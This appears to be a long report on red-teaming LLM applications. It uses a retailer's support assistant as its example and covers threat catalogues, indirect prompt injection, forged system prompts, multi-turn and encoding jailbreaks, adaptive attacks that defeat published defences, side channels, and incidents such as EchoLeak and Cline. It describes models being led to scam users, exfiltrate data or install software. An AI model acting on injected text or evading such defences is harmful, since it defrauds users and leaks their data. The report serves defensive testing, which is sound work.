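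How testers map the application depends on their access. With the source code and an hour of an administrator's time, they can do most of the mapping without sending the assistant any messages. Testers with only a login have to infer the structure from how the application behaves. They may well start by asking the assistant what tools it has, as Microsoft's team did when it used injections to discover an application's internal functions. They need to check the answer, because a model can describe a tool that doesn't exist. Testers with full access usually find more flaws per day of work, while testing with restricted access gives a better idea of what an outsider could discover.

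Forrester reports that attackers still target infrastructure, the interfaces between programs, and the pipelines that build and release software, but that these often go untested because of cost. One interviewee thought the AI label was a distraction, saying "replace the word 'AI' with any software, and you would assess these controls".

### What ATLAS and OWASP provide

Testers can take some of their categories from ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, ATLAS arranges techniques under the tactics they serve. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces the catalogue to a matrix that MITRE, Microsoft and others created in 2020, and stresses that it describes what attackers do rather than which defences to buy.

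MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in ATLAS in September 2025. The May 2026 release has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to MITRE, and much of the new material concerns AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS is now released monthly, so a test report should state which release it used.

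Each technique has a maturity grade based on evidence of its use. The lowest grade, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The filter helps when a retailer can afford two weeks of testing and has to choose between a technique shown only in a laboratory and one that criminals already use.

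Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the catalogues mainly as a source of shared names. Microsoft labels its techniques with ATLAS or ATT&CK entries whenever possible, so prompt injection appears as AML.T0051 whichever product the team attacked. The team needs both catalogues because its attacks cross from the model into conventional software. ATT&CK is still much larger than ATLAS, with 227 techniques for enterprise systems listed in MITRE's October *Updates* (2026).

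The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks. SC Media, a security news outlet, gives the 2026 order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

A tester can use the map to check where each risk on this list could arise. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place, means an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The support assistant's service account is an obvious candidate. Unbounded consumption, up from tenth, covers attacks that run up costs or make the service unavailable by using it without limit. The retailer pays for each model call, so someone could cost it money by sending 50,000 long tickets, without manipulating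 the assistant.

The ranking is less useful for deciding where to spend time. OWASP (2026) reports that it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injections, so that few successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but the counts would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection. For sensitive information disclosure, by contrast, OWASP found that expert opinion and the incident record agree closely. A retailer's own fraud records are better evidence about its attackers than either expert opinion or the incident record.

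Testers can follow the procedure in OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, which the newsletter Resilient Cyber recommends to organisations that don't know how to start. OWASP has since added the longer 2026 manual. The security company LevelBlue describes a similar seven-step process, and the first three steps (defining the goal, building the team and modelling the threats) come before any testing.

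ATLAS helps testers fill in the techniques in Microsoft's scheme. The Top 10 mostly helps with weaknesses, although some of its entries, such as misinformation, are closer to impacts. The testers and the owner still have to work out together who would want to defraud this particular retailer and the value of what those people might take, because neither resource covers that.

### How much preparation the research literature reports

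A comparison by Sinha and colleagues suggests that AI red teams often skip the preparation. They recorded which stages of an engagement were mentioned in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming, which they call cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described attacking an AI component. None reported a pre-engagement stage, where testers agree on the scope and rules, and none reported scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. The conventional papers covered the stages better, but none reported attacking an AI component.

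The figures come from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, an earlier 2025 review by several of the same researchers, published by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The security company Adversa AI adds in its summary, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks. About 5% looked at the databases behind retrieval-augmented generation, and none looked at the infrastructure on which models run. These details are second-hand, and the summary elsewhere gives the focus on jailbreaking as 85%, so the exact share is uncertain. But the pattern matches what CSET heard at its workshop about models tested in isolation.

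The comparison is fairly strong evidence about research papers but weaker evidence about what paid testers do. An academic who attacks a public model usually has no client to negotiate rules of engagement with. Conferences reward new attacks, so a researcher who planned carefully may leave the planning out of the paper. The gap on the conventional side might also reflect the age of the studies, since those written before companies put language models into their products were unlikely to describe attacking one.

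The result also depends on how the reviewers chose and read the papers. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that significant questions remained about what AI red teaming means, which makes it hard to say which papers belong in such a count. AI researchers do write about threat models. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the financial data company Bloomberg, devoted a paper to one, *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Microsoft's account describes a team that decides which harms to test for before choosing its attacks. Bloomberg and Microsoft are large companies and may not be typical, and both had reasons to publish that a small testing firm lacks. Signed rules of engagement would be better evidence of how testers prepare, but companies have little reason to make them public.

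## How testers attack the model through text it reads

Once testers have a map of the application and a list of harms, they can start trying to misdirect the model. The model's main protection is its training, which usually, but not always, makes it put the system prompt ahead of the user's messages, and both ahead of documents and web pages. David C describes such training as trying to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one.

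### One injection, step by step

In Microsoft's example of the copilot that summarises email, the scammer's message has no effect until the victim asks for a summary. The software then fetches the new messages, including the scammer's with its hidden instruction, and adds them to the model's input.

The model's training favours an ordinary summary, but the scammer's text makes a reply with the link more likely. Whether the link appears depends on the wording of the injection, the other emails, and chance, because applications commonly pick each token partly at random from the likely ones. If it does, the victim sees it in a summary from their own assistant and may not know that a stranger put it there.

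A tester who tries this attack and gets a clean summary still has to find out why. The mail system may have blocked the message, or the software may have removed the hidden text before the model received it. In either case, the test provides no evidence about the model. It is also possible that the model produced the link but the copilot blocked it from being displayed. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this type of attack "cross-prompt injection", another name for indirect prompt injection.

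### The weaknesses that attacks use

Many published attacks, including role-play jailbreaks, rely on role and context. They exploit the fact that a model responds to a request partly according to the surrounding text and usually can't check whether that text is true. In one Microsoft operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues assured a model that no users would come to harm, and it then accepted the goal of scamming people.

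Attackers can also forge authority, since the labels that mark the system prompt are text that they can imitate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that stress-tests models for AI developers. Contestants used forged system instructions against every model and for every type of misbehaviour in the contest. Some wrote text that resembled the model's own reasoning, in which it had already considered and approved the request. Others made it look as though a new session had begun under different rules.

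Some attacks take several turns. Each message looks acceptable on its own, but the model's earlier replies become part of its input, so the conversation can move gradually towards an answer the model would have refused at the start. A filter that checks one message at a time may let every message through. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Crescendo, a published method of this kind, as highly effective against a wide range of models.

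Encoding attacks work when a model can read a format that its safety training didn't cover, such as base64 or ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). Images can have a similar effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both images and text, and found that it usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when they laid the words over an image.

Attacks through retrieved content exploit the instructions that useful documents often contain. A returns policy, for example, lists the details staff should collect, and an assistant that handles returns needs to follow it. An attacker can therefore present a malicious task as a necessary step in the user's own task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common technique. It worked against a defence that repeats the user's request after the outside text,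 because the attacker's task appeared to serve that request.

The attacks worth trying depend on what the model and the application can do. An encoded attack needs a model that can read the encoding, an attack through a picture needs one that can read pictures, and an attack over several turns needs an application that keeps the conversation history. Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harms. A small model with only basic knowledge of chemistry may not need testing for help with chemical weapons.

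*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found only a limited correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable abilities but differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust.

### Comparisons with SQL injection and social engineering

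Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder and supplies the value, such as a customer's surname, separately, so the database never runs the value as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to keep the text it reads separate from its instructions, so David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix of this kind.

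The comparison with SQL injection is more helpful as a warning. The flaw is nearly 30 years old, and David C says attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected them. A decade of leaks led to safer defaults, and it is now rare in websites. David C fears that companies are repeating the pattern by adding generative AI to most applications before designing for prompt injection.

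David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program with special rights that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. The support assistant fits this description because it can issue refunds and customers can't. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The resulting advice is to limit what a misdirected model could do, and to consider not using one if the owner can't tolerate the remaining risk.

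In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026), who runs consulting services at the security company SpecterOps, considers prompt injection closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people, than to a classic software bug. In both cases the attacker uses language and context to find whatever gets the target to comply. One injection collected by Nasr and colleagues cited a new company policy to justify deleting a file, a tactic that could also fool a new employee.

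But a model differs from a human employee in several ways. A clerk who receives forty strange requests in a morning will probably tell a manager, while a model without memory between calls processes the fortieth as if it were the first. A clerk can also phone a colleague to check a story. And some attacks on models, such as inserting a finished train of thought, can't be used on a person.

Testers also have to allow for chance. Van Tuyl points out that the same injection can produce different results each time, whereas testers expect to reproduce a conventional flaw reliably. The advice is to log inputs and outputs carefully, record the conditions around each success and repeat every attack several times. One failed attempt doesn't show that the assistant is safe, and testers need repeated attempts to estimate how often an attack would work.

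### What 1.8 million attempts found

Gray Swan held its contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. The UK government's AI Security Institute and leading AI companies sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes 44 simulated scenarios, each with an agent, imitation tools, a goal for the attacker and detailed criteria for success. In one, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14 and was supposed to refuse to buy a gun. The agents ran on 22 models, whose names the contestants didn't know. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

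Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed on every targeted behaviour at least once. The paper gives a higher average success rate of 12.7% because it counts user sessions, which can each include many attempts. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For actions that an agent's rules prohibited, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

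These figures suggest that the retailer should worry more about tickets than about what its staff type, but they don't come from a controlled comparison. Contestants could choose their own methods, and one of the four categories of misbehaviour has no figure for indirect attacks. Some of the gap could come from contestants using direct attacks more on some scenarios and indirect attacks more on others.

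The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attempt at each, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. These rates don't measure how well an ordinary attacker would do, because the researchers had picked attacks already known to work. The results show that attacks carry over from one model to another, especially between models from the same company. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones. A retailer that responds to a finding by switching models would therefore need to test the attack again on the new one.

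### Whether a firmer system prompt or a filter closes the hole

Two common suggestions for protecting a vulnerable assistant are to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in tickets and to buy a filter that detects attacks. Developers of such defences have often reported near-zero success rates for attackers.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences. They found that the original tests mostly relied on fixed lists of old attacks or on attack software that nobody had adjusted to the defence. They instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the particular defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Programs generated and refined some of these attacks automatically, and others came from a contest with over 500 participants.

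| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Extra wording or markers steer the model towards the right instructions | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | A separate model looks for attacks and blocks them | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
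| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | A test unknown to the attacker shows whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Injections from a standard, fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defenses Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. On the same benchmark, a program that searched for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

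StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closest to the database remedy. Its developers trained a model to stick to its task whatever the data portion of its input contains, but this separation of task and data is still a learned tendency. Nasr and colleagues could add text only to the data portion, yet their attack succeeded in every case they tested, mostly by imitating a system prompt.

Another problem for filters is that many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors couldn't flag these without raising more false alarms on harmless text. For the retailer, a false alarm might leave an honest customer's complaint unanswered. Simpler filters that block known phrases do worse, because attackers can keep rewording an attack. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

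Nasr and colleagues designed harsh tests to find out whether each defence could fail, however much effort that took, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. When their program attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score after each try. The retailer's dishonest customer would get only a reply, perhaps a day later. But the human contestants had less information than the program and still broke every scenario in a selected set, while the program broke 69%. The contestants' result counts a scenario as broken if anyone in the group broke it, so it doesn't mean that a typical contestant could break them all.

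Even weak defences make attackers work harder. When fixed attacks succeed only 1% of the time, someone who copies an old injection from a forum will probably fail and have to invent a new one. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors help stop unsophisticated attackers, though they found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without the prompting defences. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data sections of the input made injection harder.

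System prompts also help models handle harmful requests, which are a different problem from injection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested Opus 5 on its own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The model handled harmful requests better there than without a system prompt, in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic also found that these instructions helped Mythos 5.1, another of its models.

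An attack that takes many attempts to refine also gives the defender more chances to detect it. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls so that staff can notice the failed attempts. If a fraudster needs sixty tickets to find one that triggers a false refund, the retailer has up to fifty-nine chances to catch the attack before it succeeds.

### How much resistance had improved by late 2026

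*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), summarises a later Gray Swan competition. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, using only indirect injection. They found at least one successful attack on every model, but some models failed far more often than others. As in the earlier contest, attacks carried over from the more robust models to the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

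Developers' own results from 2026 are much better than those of 2025. The Decoder, a news site, reports from Anthropic's system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the card's results for a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 came second with 2.6%. In June, Anthropic had described that model's result on a Gray Swan benchmark as the best yet.

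OpenAI reported in October that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). At those rates, one direct attack and 287 indirect attacks would succeed in every 10,000 attempts of each kind. The gap is in the same direction as in the 2025 contest, which makes it less likely that the contest result was an accident of who attacked what. A plausible reason for the gap is that an assistant can't simply ignore the documents it reads, since its task usually depends on them.

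The number of attempts an attacker can make matters as much as the success rate of one attempt. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

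If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers would have been more than 99% likely to succeed within 25 attempts. The actual rate after 200 attempts was well below that, so the chance can't have been the same for every target. Some targets were probably easy and others very hard. The retailer therefore can't learn from the average which kind its assistant is, and the difference between the two environments suggests that it can't learn this from a score for the model alone either.

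Some of the improvement in scores may also reflect the age of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an AI attacker trained to find new weaknesses, acknowledges that the company's latest models have "saturated" commonly used robustness tests. Once nearly every attack in a test fails, the test can't reveal much about untried attacks. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with fixed lists, although the newer benchmarks started from harder attacks.

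Resistance to jailbreaks has also improved but is still incomplete. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested the Anthropic models Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack. The researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful aims, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most of the attacks, but not all.

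Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, described the change to Kahn in October 2026. In the company's first contest, in September 2024, some models failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but even they usually failed within about a day. Fredrikson said that developers had since made their models substantially more robust. Attackers now need more technical skill, partly because they have to set up web pages or forum posts for an agent to find, and fewer people are able and willing to do the work. Gray Swan sells testing to these developers, so it has reason to praise their progress and to stress that they still need testing.

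The company's October contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, was its largest yet, with new scenarios due each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, presumably because they expected contestants to find attacks their own tests had missed.

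## How a manipulated model leads to harm in the surrounding system

An injection can cause a false refund or send a customer's address to a stranger only if something acts on the model's output. This is usually a program, but it can also be an employee who sends the model's draft.

### From output to action

The software around a model may pass refund requests to a payment system, queries to a database, or scripts to a code runner. Browsers also act on the model's output. If a reply contains the address of an image, the browser normally contacts that address to fetch the picture, without the user clicking anything.

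The receiving program checks the permissions of the application, not those of the person whose words influenced the model. In the support assistant example, the payment system receives a valid request from the retailer's service account, with no indication that a customer's ticket led to it.

BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), a summary of a talk about Microsoft's red team, gives a more drastic example. A company had connected a copilot to a live database, and a simple jailbreak could have let an attacker delete whole tables. The jailbreak would have produced the command, but running it also required an account with permission to delete tables.

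A false refund through the support assistant passes through six stages, and the retailer could stop it at any of them:

| Stage | What could stop a false refund | How that control could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket arrives | A filter that looks for injected instructions | The ticket reads like an ordinary complaint |
| The model reads the ticket alongside the refund rules | Training to favour the developers' instructions | The wording, or chance, leads the model to request the refund anyway |
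| The software passes the request to the refund function | A check of the order's owner, price and delivery record | The developers check the owner but not the delivery |
| A member of staff approves the refund | An approval screen with the real order details | The screen shows only the model's summary |
| The service account calls the payment system | A cap on each refund and on the daily total | An administrator has set the cap too high |
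| The money goes out | An alert for unusual refunds, with time to cancel | Nobody reads the alerts |

The first two controls depend on the ticket's wording, whereas the checks in the refund function use records that the customer can't edit. But each check covers only one kind of fraud. Checking who owns the order doesn't stop a customer from getting a refund for their own parcel when it arrived safely. To prevent that, the function has to check the delivery record.

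If an attack tricks the model but the refund function blocks it, the tester still has a finding to report. The retailer learns that its model will request false refunds and that a single check is preventing them. If a developer later removes that check to speed up the service, the attack will work.

Excess permissions weaken the later controls. The assistant may need to refund orders of up to £200, but an administrator in a hurry might give it the account the finance department uses for payments of any size. The extra access makes no difference in normal use, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

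Leaking data can take fewer steps than stealing money. The assistant can already read past cases, so an injection only has to get another customer's address into a draft that a busy employee sends. If the software displays images in drafts, the address may leak even if the employee never sends the draft. The model can put the address in the link to an image on the attacker's server, and the employee's browser sends the address to that server when it loads the image.

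### Microsoft's two cases

The Microsoft operation that combined reconnaissance, indirect injection and code execution depended on the surrounding software at every step. The model could reveal the application's internal functions because it had information about them. The injection reached the model because the application fed it outside text. The resulting script could extract private user data only because it ran somewhere with access to that data. If the testers had stopped after the first step, they would have reported only that the model revealed some function names, and the product team might reasonably have postponed a fix.

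In the second case, the model played no part. The application processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for handling audio and video. Bullwinkel and colleagues identify the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make network requests for them. The requests come from inside the company's network, so they may reach systems that outsiders can't contact. The testers scanned the application's services, uploaded a malicious video file and watched for a response containing details of internal resources.

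The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. Someone may find another flaw in FFmpeg, but the isolation makes it much less useful for this kind of attack. Changing the system prompt or the model would not have helped.

Bullwinkel and colleagues list other ordinary flaws, including passwords and keys left in source code, poor error handling, and missing checks on a program's inputs and outputs.

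### Reading encrypted replies by their size

An attacker can also get information from an AI assistant without breaking into it. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) describes a side channel, a leak through a by-product of a system's operation. Many assistants send each token to the user as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each message, so anyone watching the network traffic can work out the length of every token.

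Many sentences fit the same list of lengths. If a short sentence is missing just two nouns, one of four letters and one of five, there are nearly 800,000 grammatical ways to fill the gaps. The researchers therefore trained two language models to guess the text from the lengths. One reconstructed the opening of a reply, and the other guessed the rest sentence by sentence, using each guess as context for the next.

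Weiss and colleagues report that they accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 55%. They counted an attack as successful if the guess was close enough in meaning to the real text, and by this loose standard it succeeded on 54.5% of opening segments and 38% of entire replies. In one success, the real sentence was about alcohol harming liver function and the guess was about alcohol harming sleep. An eavesdropper would have learned that the person had asked about alcohol, but not that the question concerned the liver. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses, sent tokens in pairs, and there the attack succeeded on only 17.7% of opening segments.

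The weakness was in how the services sent their replies, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the attack as one that only more secure transmission could prevent. But assistants reuse stock phrases, especially at the start of a reply, which helped the attacker. The attack worked far better after training on GPT-4's replies than after training on general web text.

Weiss and colleagues suggested adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the whole reply at once when it is complete. Padding uses more bandwidth, and the other two make the assistant feel slower.

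Grouping tokens was not enough. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify only the topic of a conversation from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages. They sent 28 models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. That might be enough for a government looking for dissidents, but the study tested only one topic, and the 10,000-to-one figures are projections.

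They also tested three defences, including random padding, and found that each reduced the leak without eliminating it. Paganini reports in *AI chat privacy at risk* that OpenAI and later Microsoft Azure began adding random text to their streamed replies, and that Mistral introduced something similar. Microsoft tested the Azure change and found that it reduced the risk enough that the attack was no longer practical. Both findings could be true, since a partial defence may make an attack not worth the trouble, but Microsoft was assessing its own product.

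### Van Tuyl's argument about identity and access

Security testers would have recognised the FFmpeg flaw long before language models existed. Van Tuyl of SpecterOps argued in April 2026 that most risk in companies' AI systems comes from familiar failures like this one, and that the useful findings mostly concern identity and access. In security, an identity is any account that a system recognises, including those belonging to programs.

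Most companies build applications around someone else's model. To make such an application useful, they connect it to email, documents, customer records and cloud services. Each connection needs an account or an access token, a digital key that lets one program use another. Van Tuyl says that companies in a hurry to get value from AI review less before they deploy and neglect *least privilege*, the rule that each account should have only the access its task requires.

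An intruder who gets into such an application can proceed much as in any other network. They find out what its identity can reach, steal a token or a logged-in session, and use it to enter the next system. Van Tuyl thinks the difference is that AI applications concentrate so much access in one place. He is sceptical of AI agents that work inside a web browser for the same reason. Browsers hold sessions for many systems, and those sessions stay open after the user has passed the login checks.

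This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, but it comes without a count of findings, and SpecterOps sells this kind of testing. Consultants who focus on access will also tend to find access problems. Others in the field agree. The talk about Microsoft's red team gave traditional security failures "top billing" over prompt injection, citing credentials left in Copilot's source code. Goh (2026), in *Why "AI Pentesting" is the Wrong Term*, calls an AI model "just another highly privileged node on the network". Goh's employer, OffSec, sells training in attacking AI systems through the infrastructure around them, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Microsoft has less commercial reason to play down prompt injection, but its evidence also consists of selected cases.

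Van Tuyl calls prompt injection the biggest new element in testing. Of the two public incidents he discusses, Salesloft Drift closely fits his argument about identity, while Cline also involves an injection. A third incident, EchoLeak, depended on the model more than either.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

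The email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search then retrieved it along with internal documents. The email covered many common office topics, which made this more likely. The email's instructions led the model to take the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

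Four of Microsoft's safeguards failed. A classifier should have caught the injection, but the researchers had addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed those in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from any site. Copilot also didn't name the email as a source, because the email contained an instruction not to. The link filter and the list of approved sites are ordinary web defences, and a tester with no knowledge of language models could have found the gaps in both.

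Ravia says the attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents it had fetched. Copilot could read only what the employee was allowed to read, so in one sense its permissions worked. But a stranger's email entered the same input as confidential files, and the application could send data out. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's article, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products.

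*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's full fix to May 2025 and the public announcement to 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It reportedly began stripping the links and images in question from outside messages and added options to keep Copilot from using such messages in some situations. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

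Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from a working AI product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone except the researchers had used the flaw. The idea was also not entirely new. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024, fixed that July, in which a phishing email led Copilot to find sensitive information in the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click that link. EchoLeak removed the need for a click, although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question.

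Both the model and the ordinary software contributed to the leak. It would not have happened if the model had ignored the email or if the browser had had no route to the attacker's server. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its assistant Q for Business by blocking that kind of route, which it did by stopping the assistant from displaying links.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

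Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, which let it use a business's Salesforce account without a password.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded source code and added a guest user, then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9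 August, the intruder also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

One victim was the internet company Cloudflare (2025), which published a detailed timeline. The intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how the support cases were organised, how many there were and how quickly they could be exported. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes and deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. In the stolen text, it found 104 access tokens for its own services, which customers may have pasted in while asking for help. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

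Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, with help from Salesforce, and took Drift offline on 5 September. Before bringing it back on 16 September, Salesloft replaced passwords and other secrets, improved its logging and reduced permissions. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, or why it kept the tokens where it did. A later summary on the Trust Center adds that the intruder used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, but still doesn't identify how the intruder first got in.

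News reports linked the theft to "a third-party AI agent", as CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* put it, but none suggests that anyone manipulated Drift's model. The failures they describe involved source code, cloud accounts and stored keys. A red team could have sent the chatbot thousands of injections without learning anything about these failures. A program with the same connections but no AI would have been just as useful to the intruder.

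The customers' side of the connection also mattered. A chatbot that takes enquiries from website visitors probably doesn't need to export every support case. Cloudflare later advised giving outside applications only the access they need, restricting the network addresses they can connect from, and watching for unusually large exports. The support assistant's past cases could hold similar secrets if customers have typed any into their tickets.

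### The Cline supply-chain case

Cline makes an AI coding tool of the same name. On 21 December 2025, it set up an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new issue (a bug report or request) on Cline's public GitHub page. Cline acknowledges in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and that the model could run commands on the machine handling it.

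In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) found that an injection in an issue's title could make the model install an attacker's software. The model complied in every test Khan ran on a copy of Cline's project. The job that ran the model couldn't change Cline's code, and its permissions looked fairly tight. But it shared a store of reusable files with another job that published a new test version every night. An attacker could plant altered files there, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal its publishing tokens. Those tokens had excess permissions, since they could also publish the main version of the product.

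Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without a useful answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public library from which developers install software, and left the exposed one active. A management page showed no active tokens, so Cline thought it had finished. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything.

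On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Whoever held the token could have published something much more harmful. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. The package is usually downloaded around 90,000 times a week, according to the AI Incident Database. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

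It isn't certain that the thief got the token through the injection. Khan, who found signs of tampering in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February, presumes so but could not confirm how the tampering began. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states that the attacker spotted Khan's public test before the disclosure and then used the injection. Cline's account describes the route in detail but does not say that the thief took it.

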